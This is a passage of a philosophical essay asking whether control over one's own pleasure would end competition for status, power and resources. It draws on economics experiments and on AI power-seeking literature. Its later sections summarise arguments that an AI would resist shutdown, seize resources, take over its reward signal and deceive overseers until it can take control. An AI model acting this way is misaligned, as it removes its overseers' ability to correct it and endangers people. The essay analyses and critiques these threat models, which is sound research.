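The animals in those experiments were competing for more than a feeling, since high-ranking animals typically get better food and more chances to mate, as the economist Andrew Postlewaite (1997) notes in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*. A promotion would likewise bring the bridge official a higher rank than her colleagues, a bigger salary, the final say on which bridges the city repairs, and the pleasure of being promoted. Hedonic control can give her only the pleasure. How far it would reduce competition for rank therefore depends on which of these benefits people are competing for, which is hard to tell because the benefits nearly always come together.

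### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, but never defined it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without lowering their quality. Some of these limits are physical, since nobody can make another Rembrandt or another mile of coast. Others are social. A suburb stops being quiet when everyone moves there, and Hirsch thought that people enjoy leadership less when they have to share it.

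Hirsch expected that when too many people want such a good, it gets crowded, it goes to the highest bidder, or the entry requirements rise. For example, if more people study for longer to get the same number of top jobs, employers ask for higher degrees and the applicants are back where they started. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of the book, compares this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better, and soon everyone is on tiptoe and nobody has a better view.

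Hirsch argued that economic growth can never satisfy the desire for distinction or for leadership positions, and that people spend more on positional goods as they get richer. The second point is less certain, because *Are there social limits to growth?* argues that price changes could cancel the effect, so there is no general reason to expect more status-seeking in richer societies.

The economist Robert Frank uses the term differently, for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. One example is a suit for a job interview, which has to look smart beside the other candidates' suits. Access to the sea is positional in Hirsch's sense but not in Frank's, because people can enjoy swimming without caring who else swims. Tyssedal points out that people will still compete for the few houses on the beach, even if none of them cares about status.

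So deleting envy and vanity would end only some of these contests. The official and her rival could still compete for the same job because each wants to decide which bridges the city repairs.

### Competing for rank without wanting it

Postlewaite asks whether people care about rank directly or only because it affects what they and their children will consume. With Harold Cole and George Mailath, he built a model in which people want only goods for themselves and their children, not rank itself. Couples share what they own, and the richest women marry the richest men. Saving therefore pays for things later and may also lift the saver above a rival and win a richer spouse. As a result, people in the model save as if they wanted to be richer than others for its own sake.

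In another possible outcome of the model, men inherit their rank and the highest-ranked men marry the richest women. Saving then does less for a family's position, so people save less. People have the same basic desires in both societies, but those in the society where people save more would seem more eager to raise their social position.

Postlewaite has a simpler example of the same mistake. Two people with identical tastes have different friends, and each group splits its restaurant bills evenly. The one with richer friends eats at more expensive restaurants and works longer hours to pay for them, so she looks ambitious even though she only wants to have dinner with her friends.

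If the official's interest in rank is of this kind, pleasure can replace rank only if it can also replace the things that rank gets her. Postlewaite considers a similar objection from an imagined neurobiologist, who says that people don't want hamburgers, only the pattern of firing neurons that hamburgers cause. He replies that economists can ignore the neurons when they predict how many hamburgers people will buy, as long as the link between the food and the firing stays the same. Hedonic control would break that link. If the neurobiologist is right, demand for hamburgers would then collapse except among people who needed the food, and demand for promotion might also collapse except among people who needed the job for something besides pleasure.

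### Did evolution build in a taste for rank?

*Consumption and Lifestyles* (Frank, 2005) gives an evolutionary reason to think that people care about rank directly. Even in the worst famines there was some food, and it went to those who had more than their neighbours. People who cared most about their relative position would have worked hardest to improve it, so they would have been more likely to survive. Frank and Ori Heffetz, quoted in *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation* (Tyssedal, 2024), suggest that the easiest solution for evolution was "a nervous system that cared about it for its own sake".

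Postlewaite finds this evolutionary argument convincing for rank in general but not for particular kinds of rank. Evolution may have made people care about being strong or clever, but it can't have made them want the most advanced university degree. He also suggests that parents might teach their children to want to outdo others because they expect it to make the children better off. The parents would care only about their children's comfort, but the children would grow up wanting rank for its own sake.

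Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain's built-in drives, thinks explanations like Frank's describe the drive at the wrong level. He thinks people have innate drives to feel liked or admired and to feel feared, and a general ability to learn what produces those feelings. He doubts that they have an innate drive to lead or to hold high status. His view would explain why people care about their reputation on internet forums, which didn't exist when these drives evolved. Upvotes make them feel admired, so they learn to seek upvotes.

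Byrnes's view supports the idea that hedonic control would end the pursuit of rank, because it makes the innate goal a feeling. An official who could feel admired whenever she liked would already have what she was innately driven to seek. But her learned desire for promotion might outlast its original cause, like that of the girl whose parents praised her for coming top. If Frank and Heffetz are right instead, the feeling isn't the goal, and she would have to remove her desire for rank to stop pursuing it. Both views predict that people will enjoy high rank and work for it, so observing this behavior can't settle which is correct.

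### Richer, or richer than others?

In 1998 the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked respondents to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, accepting half the income in order to earn more than others.

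In a later survey, a smaller share chose the lower income in that question, 33% according to Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. The share rose to 48% when the respondent's own income in each option was four times as high. The choice was then between earning $200,000 while others earned $100,000 and earning $400,000 while others earned $800,000. This seems to fit Hirsch's prediction that people care more about position once they have the basics, although the incomes were imaginary.

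These choices don't show that people want rank for itself. A respondent could reasonably think that if everyone else earned $200,000, she would never get a house by the sea, whatever the survey told her about prices. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers design the survey and how much respondents know, and that people's real choices show more interest in what they can buy than in how they compare with others.

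People's answers also depend on which good they are asked about. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* reports that people in the 1998 survey cared most about position when asked about attractiveness or intelligence, and least when asked about holidays. In a 2005 survey by the same researchers, health and safety were among the goods for which position mattered least. Attractiveness and intelligence help people compete for partners and jobs, but a colleague's long holiday doesn't shorten yours. Perhaps people mostly want to outrank others where rank gets them something else.

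None of this shows whether people want rank itself or the pleasure it brings, because respondents could imagine feeling proud in one world and poor in the other. To separate the two, researchers could tell respondents that they would be equally happy in both worlds.

### Paying to make others poorer

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, used real money. Their 116 participants, mostly students, sat in groups of four behind screens and placed bets for ten rounds. The researchers gave two members of each group, chosen by alphabetical order of surname, extra money to bet with and then a gift, worth £4.80 in all. By the end of the betting, these two had about £11 each on average, and the other two had about £6.

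All four could then destroy one another's money anonymously. It cost between 2p and 25p to destroy a pound, depending on the session, and nobody could keep any of what they destroyed. Even so, 62.5% of participants destroyed some, and the average participant lost almost half of their earnings. The price didn't clearly affect how many people did it. When the price was 25p, participants spent nearly 15% of their own earnings on destroying other people's money.

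This rules out greed as the motive, and most participants did take the most from the richest. But the poorer pair cared more about whether the others deserved their money than about relative position. They took much more of the money that came from the unfair gifts than from lucky bets. Some of the favoured players were also motivated by revenge in advance, because they expected to lose money. One wrote that he knew the others would target him, "So I fried them first".

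Other experiments also weaken the case for a pure desire for rank. In Dawes, Fowler and colleagues' *Egalitarian motives in humans*, participants paid to lower some people's incomes but also to raise others', which is hard to explain if they wanted to be on top. In another money-burning experiment, people destroyed more when they were ahead than when they were behind. The pattern reversed when the researchers described the same choice as creating money instead of destroying it.

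Suppose one of Zizzo and Oswald's poorer players could have switched off her envy before choosing whether to destroy another player's money. If she wanted to destroy it because the gift annoyed her, switching off the envy would have cost her less, even when destroying each pound cost only 2p. But she might have destroyed the money anyway if she thought nobody should profit from the first letter of their surname. The experiment can't show how many participants had each motive.

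She might also have had a practical reason to keep her envy. Tyssedal describes two hunters who need each other to bring down a stag, although one is much more skilled. If the weaker hunter would rather go home with a hare than see his partner get more than he does, the stronger one has to offer him half. If the weaker hunter had deleted his envy, he would accept a smaller share, because any decent piece of stag is better than a hare.

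But the same envy can also stop hunters from cooperating. Suppose two hunters each get 10 if they hunt the stag together. A hunter who goes after hares gets 4, and one who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Hunters who care only about how much they get do best by cooperating. If they care most about being ahead, each does best by hunting hares while the other waits, because he then gets 4 more than the other, while hunting the stag together would leave them equal. Removing the desire for rank would make this cooperation easier, though it could also make people easier to exploit. Tyssedal adds that when hunters meet repeatedly, the desire to get ahead of everyone else can give them a reason to cooperate.

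### Paying for applause

The experiment closest to a test of whether people want status for its own sake is in Huberman, Loch and Önçüler's *Status as a Valued Resource* (2004). Students at the University of Pennsylvania played in groups of four, and each began with 30 cards. In the first stage, each player gave up some of their cards. The experimenter shuffled these together and drew one, and its owner went on to the second stage. The winner's chance of getting $20 there was equal to the share of the original 30 cards they had kept. A player who gave up 20 cards was more likely to win the first stage than one who gave up 10, but then had only a one-in-three chance of the money.

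For 36 of the 80 students, the experimenters publicly announced who won the first stage and encouraged the rest of the group to congratulate the winner. These students spent 17.72 cards on average, compared with 16.09 among the 44 who played without an announcement. If every player had cared only about the money and expected the same of the others, each would have spent about 13.

The researchers concluded that people value status as an end in itself and will give up money for it. But the amount was small. For a player whose three opponents each spent 17.72 cards, raising her own spending from 16.09 to 17.72 lowered her expected winnings from about $2.15 to about $2.05. The whole increase also came from the men, who spent 16.68 cards without the announcement and 19.70 with it, while the women spent about 15.3 either way. According to a summary of their article *Status*, Öncüler, Huberman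 and Loch also ran the game in Hong Kong, Turkey and Germany.

"An end in itself" here means that status wasn't a means to money, though it could still have been a means to pleasure. Three of the five men who won the first stage commented that it was "nice to get applause", and one of the four women said she was a bit embarrassed. If the men spent extra cards because applause is nice, a switch that supplied the same feeling would have saved them about 10 cents. The players may also have taken the announcement as a sign that the experimenters thought the first stage was worth winning.

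In a different experiment, some people paid to raise their own rank artificially, although a higher rank brought them no money. They knew they had bought the result, so they can't have been paying to be better than the others. They must have wanted to look better or feel better, and hedonic control could help with feeling better.

Anderson and colleagues also call the desire for status "fundamental", a term that is easy to misread. By their definition, a fundamental motive must affect people's long-term well-being, guide a wide range of behaviour, be more than a by-product of another motive, and appear across cultures and personalities. Gaining status must also feel good and losing it must feel bad. The only other motive they tested as a possible source of the desire for status was the need to belong. They found, for example, that people who had more respect were happier even after allowing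 for how well liked they felt. They did not test whether people want respect for the pleasure it gives.

The evidence they review does show how much rank affects people's feelings. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted long-term emotions better than the satisfaction of any other need in the study. When business students graduated and took jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their status. People who lose their jobs also suffer more when everyone around them is employed.

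These results give defenders of hedonic control an argument. If low status makes so many people miserable, a switch that removed the misery would do a great deal of good, even if everyone kept competing. But the results don't show why people compete. People may seek respect because it makes them happy, or, as Butler thought, respect may make them happy because they already wanted it.

### Being in charge, or being left alone

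Experiments on power support a different answer from those on status. *Allure of Power (2025)* cites studies in which people preferred to make decisions themselves even when this did not increase their payoffs. Some researchers attribute this to an illusion of control, and others to a desire for autonomy. The paper adds that people can also want power over others because they care how much others get. For example, a manager who thinks the cleaners deserve better pay needs the authority to raise it, because feeling powerful would not increase their pay.

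In *Power and Choice*, Ena Inesi and her colleagues propose that power and choice both give people a sense of personal control, so having one makes them want the other less. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, people who lack power are eager for choice, while people with plenty of choice don't strive as much for power. This is one of the few findings that show something else can substitute for power.

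A set of nine studies from Europe, the United States and India divides power into influence over others and freedom from their influence. People who experienced a powerful position as a source of freedom wanted power more, but experiencing it as a source of influence did not predict how much they wanted it. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also reduced the desire for power. If most people wanted control over others for its own sake, gaining some should have satisfied them at least a little, unless the desire is as insatiable as Russell thought.

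This is good news for anyone who wants less competition for power, because autonomy is much less positional than authority. Only one person can run the department, but the city could let every engineer choose her own hours. It is less clear that hedonic control would reduce the competition. If the official's boss called her in on a Saturday, she could use the switch to feel free as she drove to the office, or at least not mind going, but she would still lose her Saturday. Not minding may be enough if she wants promotion because she hates taking orders, but not if she wants it so that she can spend Saturdays with her mother.

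### How much would a contest shrink?

So people probably want rank for several reasons at once, and pleasure is one of them. A simple contest shows what would happen if hedonic control removed only that part. Two rivals want the same promotion, which is worth 100 to each of them. Each one's chance of winning is her share of the total effort. If the official puts in x and her rival puts in y, her expected gain is

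100 × x/(x + y) − x.

She does best by raising her effort until one more unit adds exactly one unit to her expected prize. When both rivals do this, each puts in a quarter of what the prize is worth, or 25. Each then has an even chance of winning, so her expected prize is 50 and her expected gain, after subtracting her effort, is 25. If one of them put in 30 while the other stayed at 25, her chance of winning would rise to about 55%, but her expected gain would fall to about 24.5.

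Suppose that 60 of the 100 was the pleasure of winning, and that both rivals can now have this pleasure free. The promotion is then worth 40 to each of them, for the salary and the bridges, and each spends 10. Each rival gets 60 from the switch and another 10 on average from the contest, so she is much better off than before. Total effort falls from 50 to 20. This is a 60% drop, equal to the share of the prize that was pleasure, and the contest would end only if that share were 100%.

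The real share could be smaller or larger. If the official enjoys only promotions she has earned, the switch supplies less than 60. If she also gives up some of her desire to outrank her rival, the promotion is worth less than 40. If wanting works separately from liking, as Berridge argues, she may go on putting in 25 out of drive alone, though she gains nothing from the extra 15.

The calculation also assumes that effort is as unpleasant as before. Much of what makes competing for a promotion unpleasant is boredom, anxiety and the humiliation of having to be nice to people one dislikes, and the switch could remove that too. Suppose it reduces the unpleasantness of each unit of effort from 1 to 0.4. Each rival then does best by putting in 40/(4 × 0.4) = 25 units, the same as before the switch. The prize has lost 60% of its value, but effort is also 60% less unpleasant, so the rivals compete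 exactly as hard as they did before. I think supporters of the claim tend to overlook this.

### Rank when everything else is plentiful

In the world of plenty described in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, positional goods would still be scarce. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, people there would probably still value surpassing one another, for instance by having tickets to the most popular events. Chess has become more popular since a computer first beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so players evidently still want to beat each other even though a machine could beat them all.

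Bostrom treats some of this competition as a failure of coordination, like standing on tiptoe at the circus. If everyone agreed to stop, they would have more time for better things. But he thinks other contests, such as sport, are valuable in themselves and worth keeping.

Bostrom expects much competition to remain even in a world where everyone could have perfect bliss. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that the inhabitants know how to wirehead safely, and could add a feeling of deep meaning if plain pleasure seemed too shallow. For those who would still regard that as cheating, Bostrom offers games and challenges, such as climbing Everest on foot when a machine could put them on the summit in a moment. This is only his guess about what people would want, but it is striking because he takes wireheading so seriously.

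According to the review, sport would probably not stay interesting. If everyone had an artificial body, the richest player could buy the best one and win, so a harmless pastime would give people a reason to compete for money. The review also suggests that politics, which Bostrom barely discusses, could be a source of meaning. People would still disagree about how to run utopia, for example whether to rescue a climber who had agreed in advance not to be saved. If blissful people took up politics to give their lives a purpose, control over pleasure would have given them a new motive to pursue power.

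The economist Vlad Tarko is more optimistic about competition for rank. He accepts, in the abstract of his 2025 paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests*, that contests for position become more prominent as societies get richer. But he argues that markets tend to break up the worst contests into many competing hierarchies and turn the most damaging ones into more useful ones, while governments often prop up a single hierarchy. This fits Anderson and colleagues' point that status is local. For example, an engineer nobody notices at work may be the most respected person in her climbing club.

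Hedonic control could speed this up. People who can choose what pleases them could learn to care about a hierarchy in which they have a good chance of rising, and lose interest in the others. That might satisfy most people who want respect. It would do less for people who want power, because leading a climbing club, for example, doesn't let them decide which bridges the city repairs.

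## Would a contented agent still need resources?

Suppose the bridge official now wants only to feel as good as possible. She sets her pleasure to the maximum, but she still has to eat, replace the battery in the implant that keeps her happy every few years, and stop anyone from breaking in and removing it. For one person over an ordinary lifetime, a pension and a secure home would probably be enough. But an agent that could live for thousands of years, or enlarge its own brain, might have a use for far more resources, even if it cared only about its own pleasure.

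### Pleasure multiplied by time

Victor Argonov (2014), in *The Pleasure Principle as a Tool for Scientific Forecasting of Human Self-Evolution*, tries to predict what people will do once they can reprogram their own motivations. He turns psychological hedonism into four postulates that he thinks brain research could test:

1. A single physical quantity in the brain, which he calls comfort, determines everything a conscious creature deliberately does. The creature either seeks as much comfort as possible or only avoids negative comfort.
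2. Comfort is the physical counterpart of pleasure. It is positive when the creature feels good and negative when it suffers.
3. Comfort has a similar physical basis in all conscious creatures.
4. Intelligent creatures aim above all for the greatest total comfort over the time they can foresee, and expecting a greater total makes them feel better now.

Argonov calls this total utility. It equals average expected comfort multiplied by time, or

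Q = q × T.

Argonov gives the example of a dog that sees some food and feels good, then notices a man with a stick guarding it. The dog expects pain, feels afraid and runs away. Humans can plan for most of their lives, so Argonov expects them to want a longer life as long as they think it will be pleasant. Removing their instinctive fear of death would not change that. Hedonic control would give a hedonist more to lose by dying, because ten years of life are worth 20 at a comfort of 2 and 100 at a comfort of 10.

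The model's first two postulates are a problem if it is meant to describe how people behave. In Berridge's experiments, rats without dopamine enjoyed sugar but made no effort to get it, which is hard to explain if one quantity governs both pleasure and action. The model works better as an account of what a consistent hedonist would do.

Hedonic control also casts doubt on the fourth postulate. The dog runs away because what it expects makes it feel worse now, but an agent that holds its comfort at the maximum feels equally good whatever it expects. Argonov accepts that people who permanently stimulated their pleasure would have no motivation to do anything. The agents in his forecasts must therefore either let their expectations affect their feelings or plan ahead without a feeling to prompt them.

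### Does a bigger brain feel more?

Argonov expects people with control over their motivations to make their lives longer and more comfortable. He thinks how peacefully they do this depends on what pleasure physically is, which nobody knows.

Pleasure may depend on a total quantity, such as the amount of opioids in the brain. A bigger brain could then feel more pleasure, limited only by the supply of matter and energy. In this "extensive scenario", whoever had more resources could be happier, and Argonov expects more violent conflicts than today's over money or natural resources. Some people might agree to keep the peace for their own safety, but he thinks the population would shrink while the survivors grew more powerful, until a few enormous individuals divided up the universe. They could avoid conflict if they could merge their minds.

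Suppose an agent in this scenario has a comfort of 10 and expects to live for 100 years, so its utility is 10 × 100 = 1,000. If taking a neighbour's matter doubled its comfort to 20, it would gain as long as it still expected to live for more than 50 years. Pearce's point that people don't have to ration well-being would no longer hold, because one agent's pleasure would use up matter that another could have used for its own.

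Alternatively, pleasure may depend on a concentration, such as the amount of opioids per cubic centimetre of brain. Once the concentration was ideal, a bigger brain would add no pleasure. Comfort would be at its maximum, and only lifespan could still increase. Argonov calls this the "intensive scenario" and expects it to be more peaceful, because extra resources would not lengthen life in proportion and fighting might shorten it. He thinks people would probably program themselves for useful work in medicine, security and energy production.

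A point that Argonov makes only in a footnote weakens this scenario. Time can seem to pass faster or slower, and he suggests that comfort should be pleasure multiplied by the speed of subjective time. A mind that ran twice as fast would experience two years of bliss in every calendar year. If extra energy or computing power made a mind run faster, it would still have a reason to acquire them after its pleasure peaked, at least until its speed also reached a limit.

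### When is a longer life worth a fight?

Agents might not be peaceful even if both pleasure and speed have reached their limits. Suppose an agent is as happy as it can be and has a constant 1% risk of dying each year. Its expected lifespan is 1/0.01, or 100 years. Its neighbour owns resources, such as spare parts and a bomb shelter, that would halve the risk to 0.5%. If the agent could get them without a fight, it could expect to live for 200 years.

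Suppose that seizing the neighbour's resources starts a lasting conflict. If the conflict adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, the total is 0.7% and the agent can expect about 143 more years, so it should seize the resources. If the conflict adds 2 points, the total is 2.5% and the agent can expect only 40 more years, so it should leave its neighbour alone. The agent is equally contented in both cases, so the right choice depends on how dangerous the conflict would be.

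The agent breaks even if the conflict adds 0.5 percentage points, which is half its original risk. An agent that starts with a yearly risk of 0.1% would break even at 0.05 points, so very safe agents have more reason to avoid long feuds. This supports Argonov's forecast.

Suppose instead that the agent faces a single fight, in which it either dies at once or wins the resources and has no further trouble. Winning would double its expected lifespan, so the fight is worthwhile if the chance of dying is less than 50%, however safe the agent was to begin with. A perfectly happy agent that cared only about its expected total pleasure would therefore accept a 49% chance of immediate death, which few happy people would.

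The result also depends on how far resources can reduce risk. If every doubling of an agent's resources halved its annual risk, its expected lifespan would grow in proportion to its resources, and the intensive scenario would give it as much reason to accumulate them as the extensive one. But if no defence could bring the annual risk below 0.2%, its expected lifespan could never exceed 500 years, and beyond a certain point more resources would hardly extend it.

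Agents might also find resources that nobody else is using. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that an AI able to expand in space would have less reason for conflict on Earth in the near term. But it treats control over rewards as a separate cause of conflict, because an AI whose reward depends on human feedback may gain by taking control of that feedback, no matter how many resources it has in space.

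### Power as a means to almost anything

Argonov's hedonists are one case of a more general pattern. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot built to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off, and it would break into other computers and steal resources to play more.

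Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples include survival, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom also considered an agent much like the contented official: a superintelligence without rivals, with a virtual world to enjoy. He thought it could use more computing power than its mind and that world required, because extra resources could help it run faster, last longer, make backups and build defences. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use matter from elsewhere to protect that planet. Acquiring the matter might also take little effort, since a single self-copying probe might eventually colonise much of the observable universe.

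He was less sure about agents that lack such technology or face rivals of similar strength. They may not find expansion worthwhile, for much the same reason that Argonov's agents keep the peace.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the thesis more precise. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can choose between, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose we know nothing about an agent's goals, and it can move to a position that keeps all its present lotteries and adds new ones. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to move than to stay, because moving removes no options and may add a better one.

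The result is stronger if the new position expands the agent's choices in every direction, so that it can always shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. The agent is then practically certain to move, because it can make whichever outcome it prefers more likely. It will even risk a bad result to get there if the risk is small enough, as in the example of fighting for a neighbour's bomb shelter. Money and energy come close to giving this kind of power. Survival usually does too, since a living agent can do nothing, just like a dead one, but can also act.

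Two of Tarsney's assumptions may fail for agents with hedonic control. He assumes the agent prefers some outcomes to others, because an agent that likes them all equally has no real goals. He also assumes the agent is certain its preferences will never change. An agent that can delete its desires might decide to want nothing more, and extra power would then be useless to it.

Tarsney also found that the thesis often predicts little, because real choices usually involve giving something up. If the official can run either the bridges or the parks department, each job lets her do things the other doesn't, and nobody can say which gives her more power without knowing what she wants. He thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

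### Guarding the reward

In Omohundro's talk, the chess robot keeps count of its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can wirehead by raising the number directly. But it might still seek more resources, because storing a larger number eventually takes more memory. The robot would then be in a version of Argonov's extensive scenario.

The computer scientists Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne studied an agent whose reward has a maximum, as pleasure does in the intensive scenario. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains their 2022 argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An AI reads the number through a camera and tries to maximise it. The AI can't tell from experience whether its reward depends on the number on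 the box or the one the camera records, so it tests this by putting a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so it then tries to make sure that the camera records a 1 forever.

Once the camera sees a 1, the AI can't get a higher reward. It can only improve the chance that the reward continues, which puts it in nearly the same position as Argonov's agents once their pleasure has reached its limit. Argonov expected those agents to be fairly peaceful, but Cohen and his colleagues expect the AI to want all the usable energy on Earth, because more energy could always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people would damage the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says this would leave no energy for growing food.

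The two forecasts differ mainly in how dangerous they assume conflict is. Argonov's agents live among others who could kill them, whereas Cohen and his colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced AI could gain enormous power and would beat humans in a direct contest. In the survival calculation, fighting would then be worthwhile even if the extra energy made the camera only slightly safer, because it would add almost nothing to the AI's risk.

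An agent may also seek power before it has any control over its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the possibility of later seizing control of its reward would give an AI reasons to survive, gain power and deceive people in the meantime. It might behave well only to avoid suspicion, because it could give itself far more reward after taking over. Similarly, a person who expected a perfect but expensive pleasure switch to go on sale in ten years might pursue money more eagerly until then.

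These forecasts apply only to agents that plan ahead. Tomasik (2014) describes a light-seeking robot that stumbles on a bulb and presses itself against it forever, accomplishing nothing else, much like the rats that starved while stimulating their brains. Like Bostrom, he thinks agents with goals in the outside world would usually avoid wireheading. He expects that agents that understand the world well enough to take over the Earth would spread into space, if only to protect themselves and gain more computing power.

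### How much power would they pursue?

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that such arguments often show only that power would be useful. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

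He also criticises a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent must end up in one of three states, and it reaches one by shutting itself down and the other two by staying on. If we don't know what it wants, each state is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a two-in-three chance that it would rather stay on.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds a place called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave, and where it only does harmless things in its head, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains ten of the 13 possible states, the same reasoning gives a 77% chance that the agent would rather spend the rest of its existence counting sheep than do anything in the outside world. A sensible reply is that the agent would see that the ten dream states are much alike and not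 care which one it was in. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that counting states then can't show that the agent would avoid being shut down either.

Dreamland resembles a life of perfect hedonic control, except that nothing can interrupt it. A real agent that wanted to count sheep forever would need a brain or computer that kept working, so it might try to secure energy before it started. We can't infer how much energy it would try to secure from the number of dream states.

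The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has also questioned whether most goals lead to power-seeking. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that when we know little about an agent's goals, we can expect it to favour keeping its options open, keeping its present goals and leaving less to chance, but not necessarily to seek power over others. Disempowering humanity could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with. Tarsney reports that Gallow also warns against defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, because power would then be useful by definition and the thesis would no longer be interesting.

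These criticisms weaken the inference from what most possible goals would favour to how a particular agent will behave. In Thorstad's example, a man who helps an old lady across the street could in theory have had values that favoured robbing her, but we can infer little from that about what he will do. The argument about the camera doesn't depend on counting possible goals, because we already know that a pure hedonist wants pleasure.

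The bank example is also less reassuring about a pure hedonist than about most people. The official loves her mother and believes in fairness, so she might refuse to hurt anyone to protect her implant. A pure hedonist has no such scruples, and would leave the bank alone only if the robbery was likely to reduce its own pleasure. Thorstad notes that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, but a pure hedonist could understand why robbery is wrong and not care.

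The claim that hedonic control would end the pursuit of power is hard to defend even for a pure hedonist, the agent it fits best. A pure hedonist that plans far ahead has no moral reason not to make its pleasure safer at someone else's expense.

### Agents that have had enough

An agent that wanted only enough pleasure would behave differently from one that wanted as much as possible. Argonov's first postulate allows for a creature that acts only to avoid negative comfort and ignores chances to feel better as long as it feels all right. He compares this with bacteria, which wander at random when they have plenty of nutrients and swim in a constant direction when they run short. In the extensive scenario, such agents would have no reason to seize matter just to become happier.

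A contented agent might still want resources to make sure it stays comfortable. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are really 32, and then check again. Each check would help less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, it will keep going. Similarly, a person who wants only modest comfort, but wants to be as certain as possible of having it, could keep buying batteries forever.

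A contented agent would also have to be content with enough certainty. This would make it less greedy, but only while it had enough. Suppose an agent is satisfied with any expected lifespan of at least 100 years. If its yearly risk of death were 1%, its expected lifespan would be 100 years, so it would leave its neighbour's bomb shelter alone, even though the shelter could give it another 100 years. If floods then raised the risk to 2%, its expected lifespan would fall to 50 years, and it would have a reason to take the shelter.

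An agent that gave even a little weight to saving effort would also limit how much certainty it sought. The paperclip AI would stop checking once the added certainty was no longer worth the effort. People get tired, so they would probably reach this point quite soon. But a machine that could acquire resources with almost no effort might reach it only after taking far more than other agents could spare.

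Impatience can have a similar effect to contentment. Suppose the official values each future year of bliss half as much as the year before. Halving her yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5% would then increase the value of her future by only about 0.5%, so she would hardly fight for it. If she valued each year 99% as much as the year before, the increase would be about 33%. But impatience wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from expanding if it could put off using the resources that expansion requires. Bostrom points out that an agent that cares little about the distant future also cares little about the resources it would use to launch a probe then.

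Someone who didn't mind how long her pleasure lasted would have the least use for resources. If the official could delete desires, she could remove her wish to go on living along with her ambition. She would then have no reason to seize anything to prolong her pleasure, or even to replace the battery or get up for dinner, so she would depend on someone else who still cared about keeping her alive.

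## Would bribes, threats and abuse of office lose their force?

If the bridge official stays in her job, her signature still releases the city's money, so other people still have reasons to bribe or threaten her. Bribes work mainly through temptation and threats mainly through fear, and hedonic control could let her remove either feeling without the other. Which one she removes matters because fear of punishment helps keep officials honest.

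### What a bribe has to outweigh

Suppose the official takes a bribe whenever its pull exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by her dread of the penalty:

B > p × D.

A contractor offers an official a bribe whose appeal to her is 100. If she takes it, she has a 10% chance of being caught, and her dread of dismissal and prison is 1,500. She refuses because that dread, weighted by the chance of being caught, is 0.1 × 1,500 = 150, which is more than the bribe's appeal.

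If she switches off temptation, the pull of the envelope falls to 0 and she refuses bribes of any size. If she switches off fear instead, the pull stays at 100 and nothing outweighs it, so she accepts. Most people would probably switch off fear first, because dread is unpleasant, while thinking about the money can be enjoyable.

She could also turn both feelings down partway. If she halves them, she compares a temptation of 50 with a fear of 75 and still refuses, since only the ratio matters. If she leaves temptation at full strength, she accepts this bribe once her fear drops below two-thirds of its old level.

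But people can take a penalty seriously without fearing it. Most drivers pay for parking without dreading the fine. Suppose that 900 of the official's 1,500 is dread, and the other 600 is the loss of things she would value even when calm, such as the salary that pays for the nursing home. Without the dread, the expected penalty is 60, so she takes the bribe. If the loss without dread were 1,200, the expected penalty would be 120 and she would still refuse. Losing her fear leads her to take the bribe only if that loss is below 1,000.

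The appeal of the bribe can be split in the same way. Perhaps 30 of the 100 is the thrill of easy money and 70 is the help it would give her mother. If she switches off both the thrill and the dread, she compares 70 with 60 and takes the bribe she refused when she felt both. The city could respond by checking its tenders more often. If that raised the chance of detection from 10% to 12%, the expected penalty would rise from 60 to 72 and she would refuse again.

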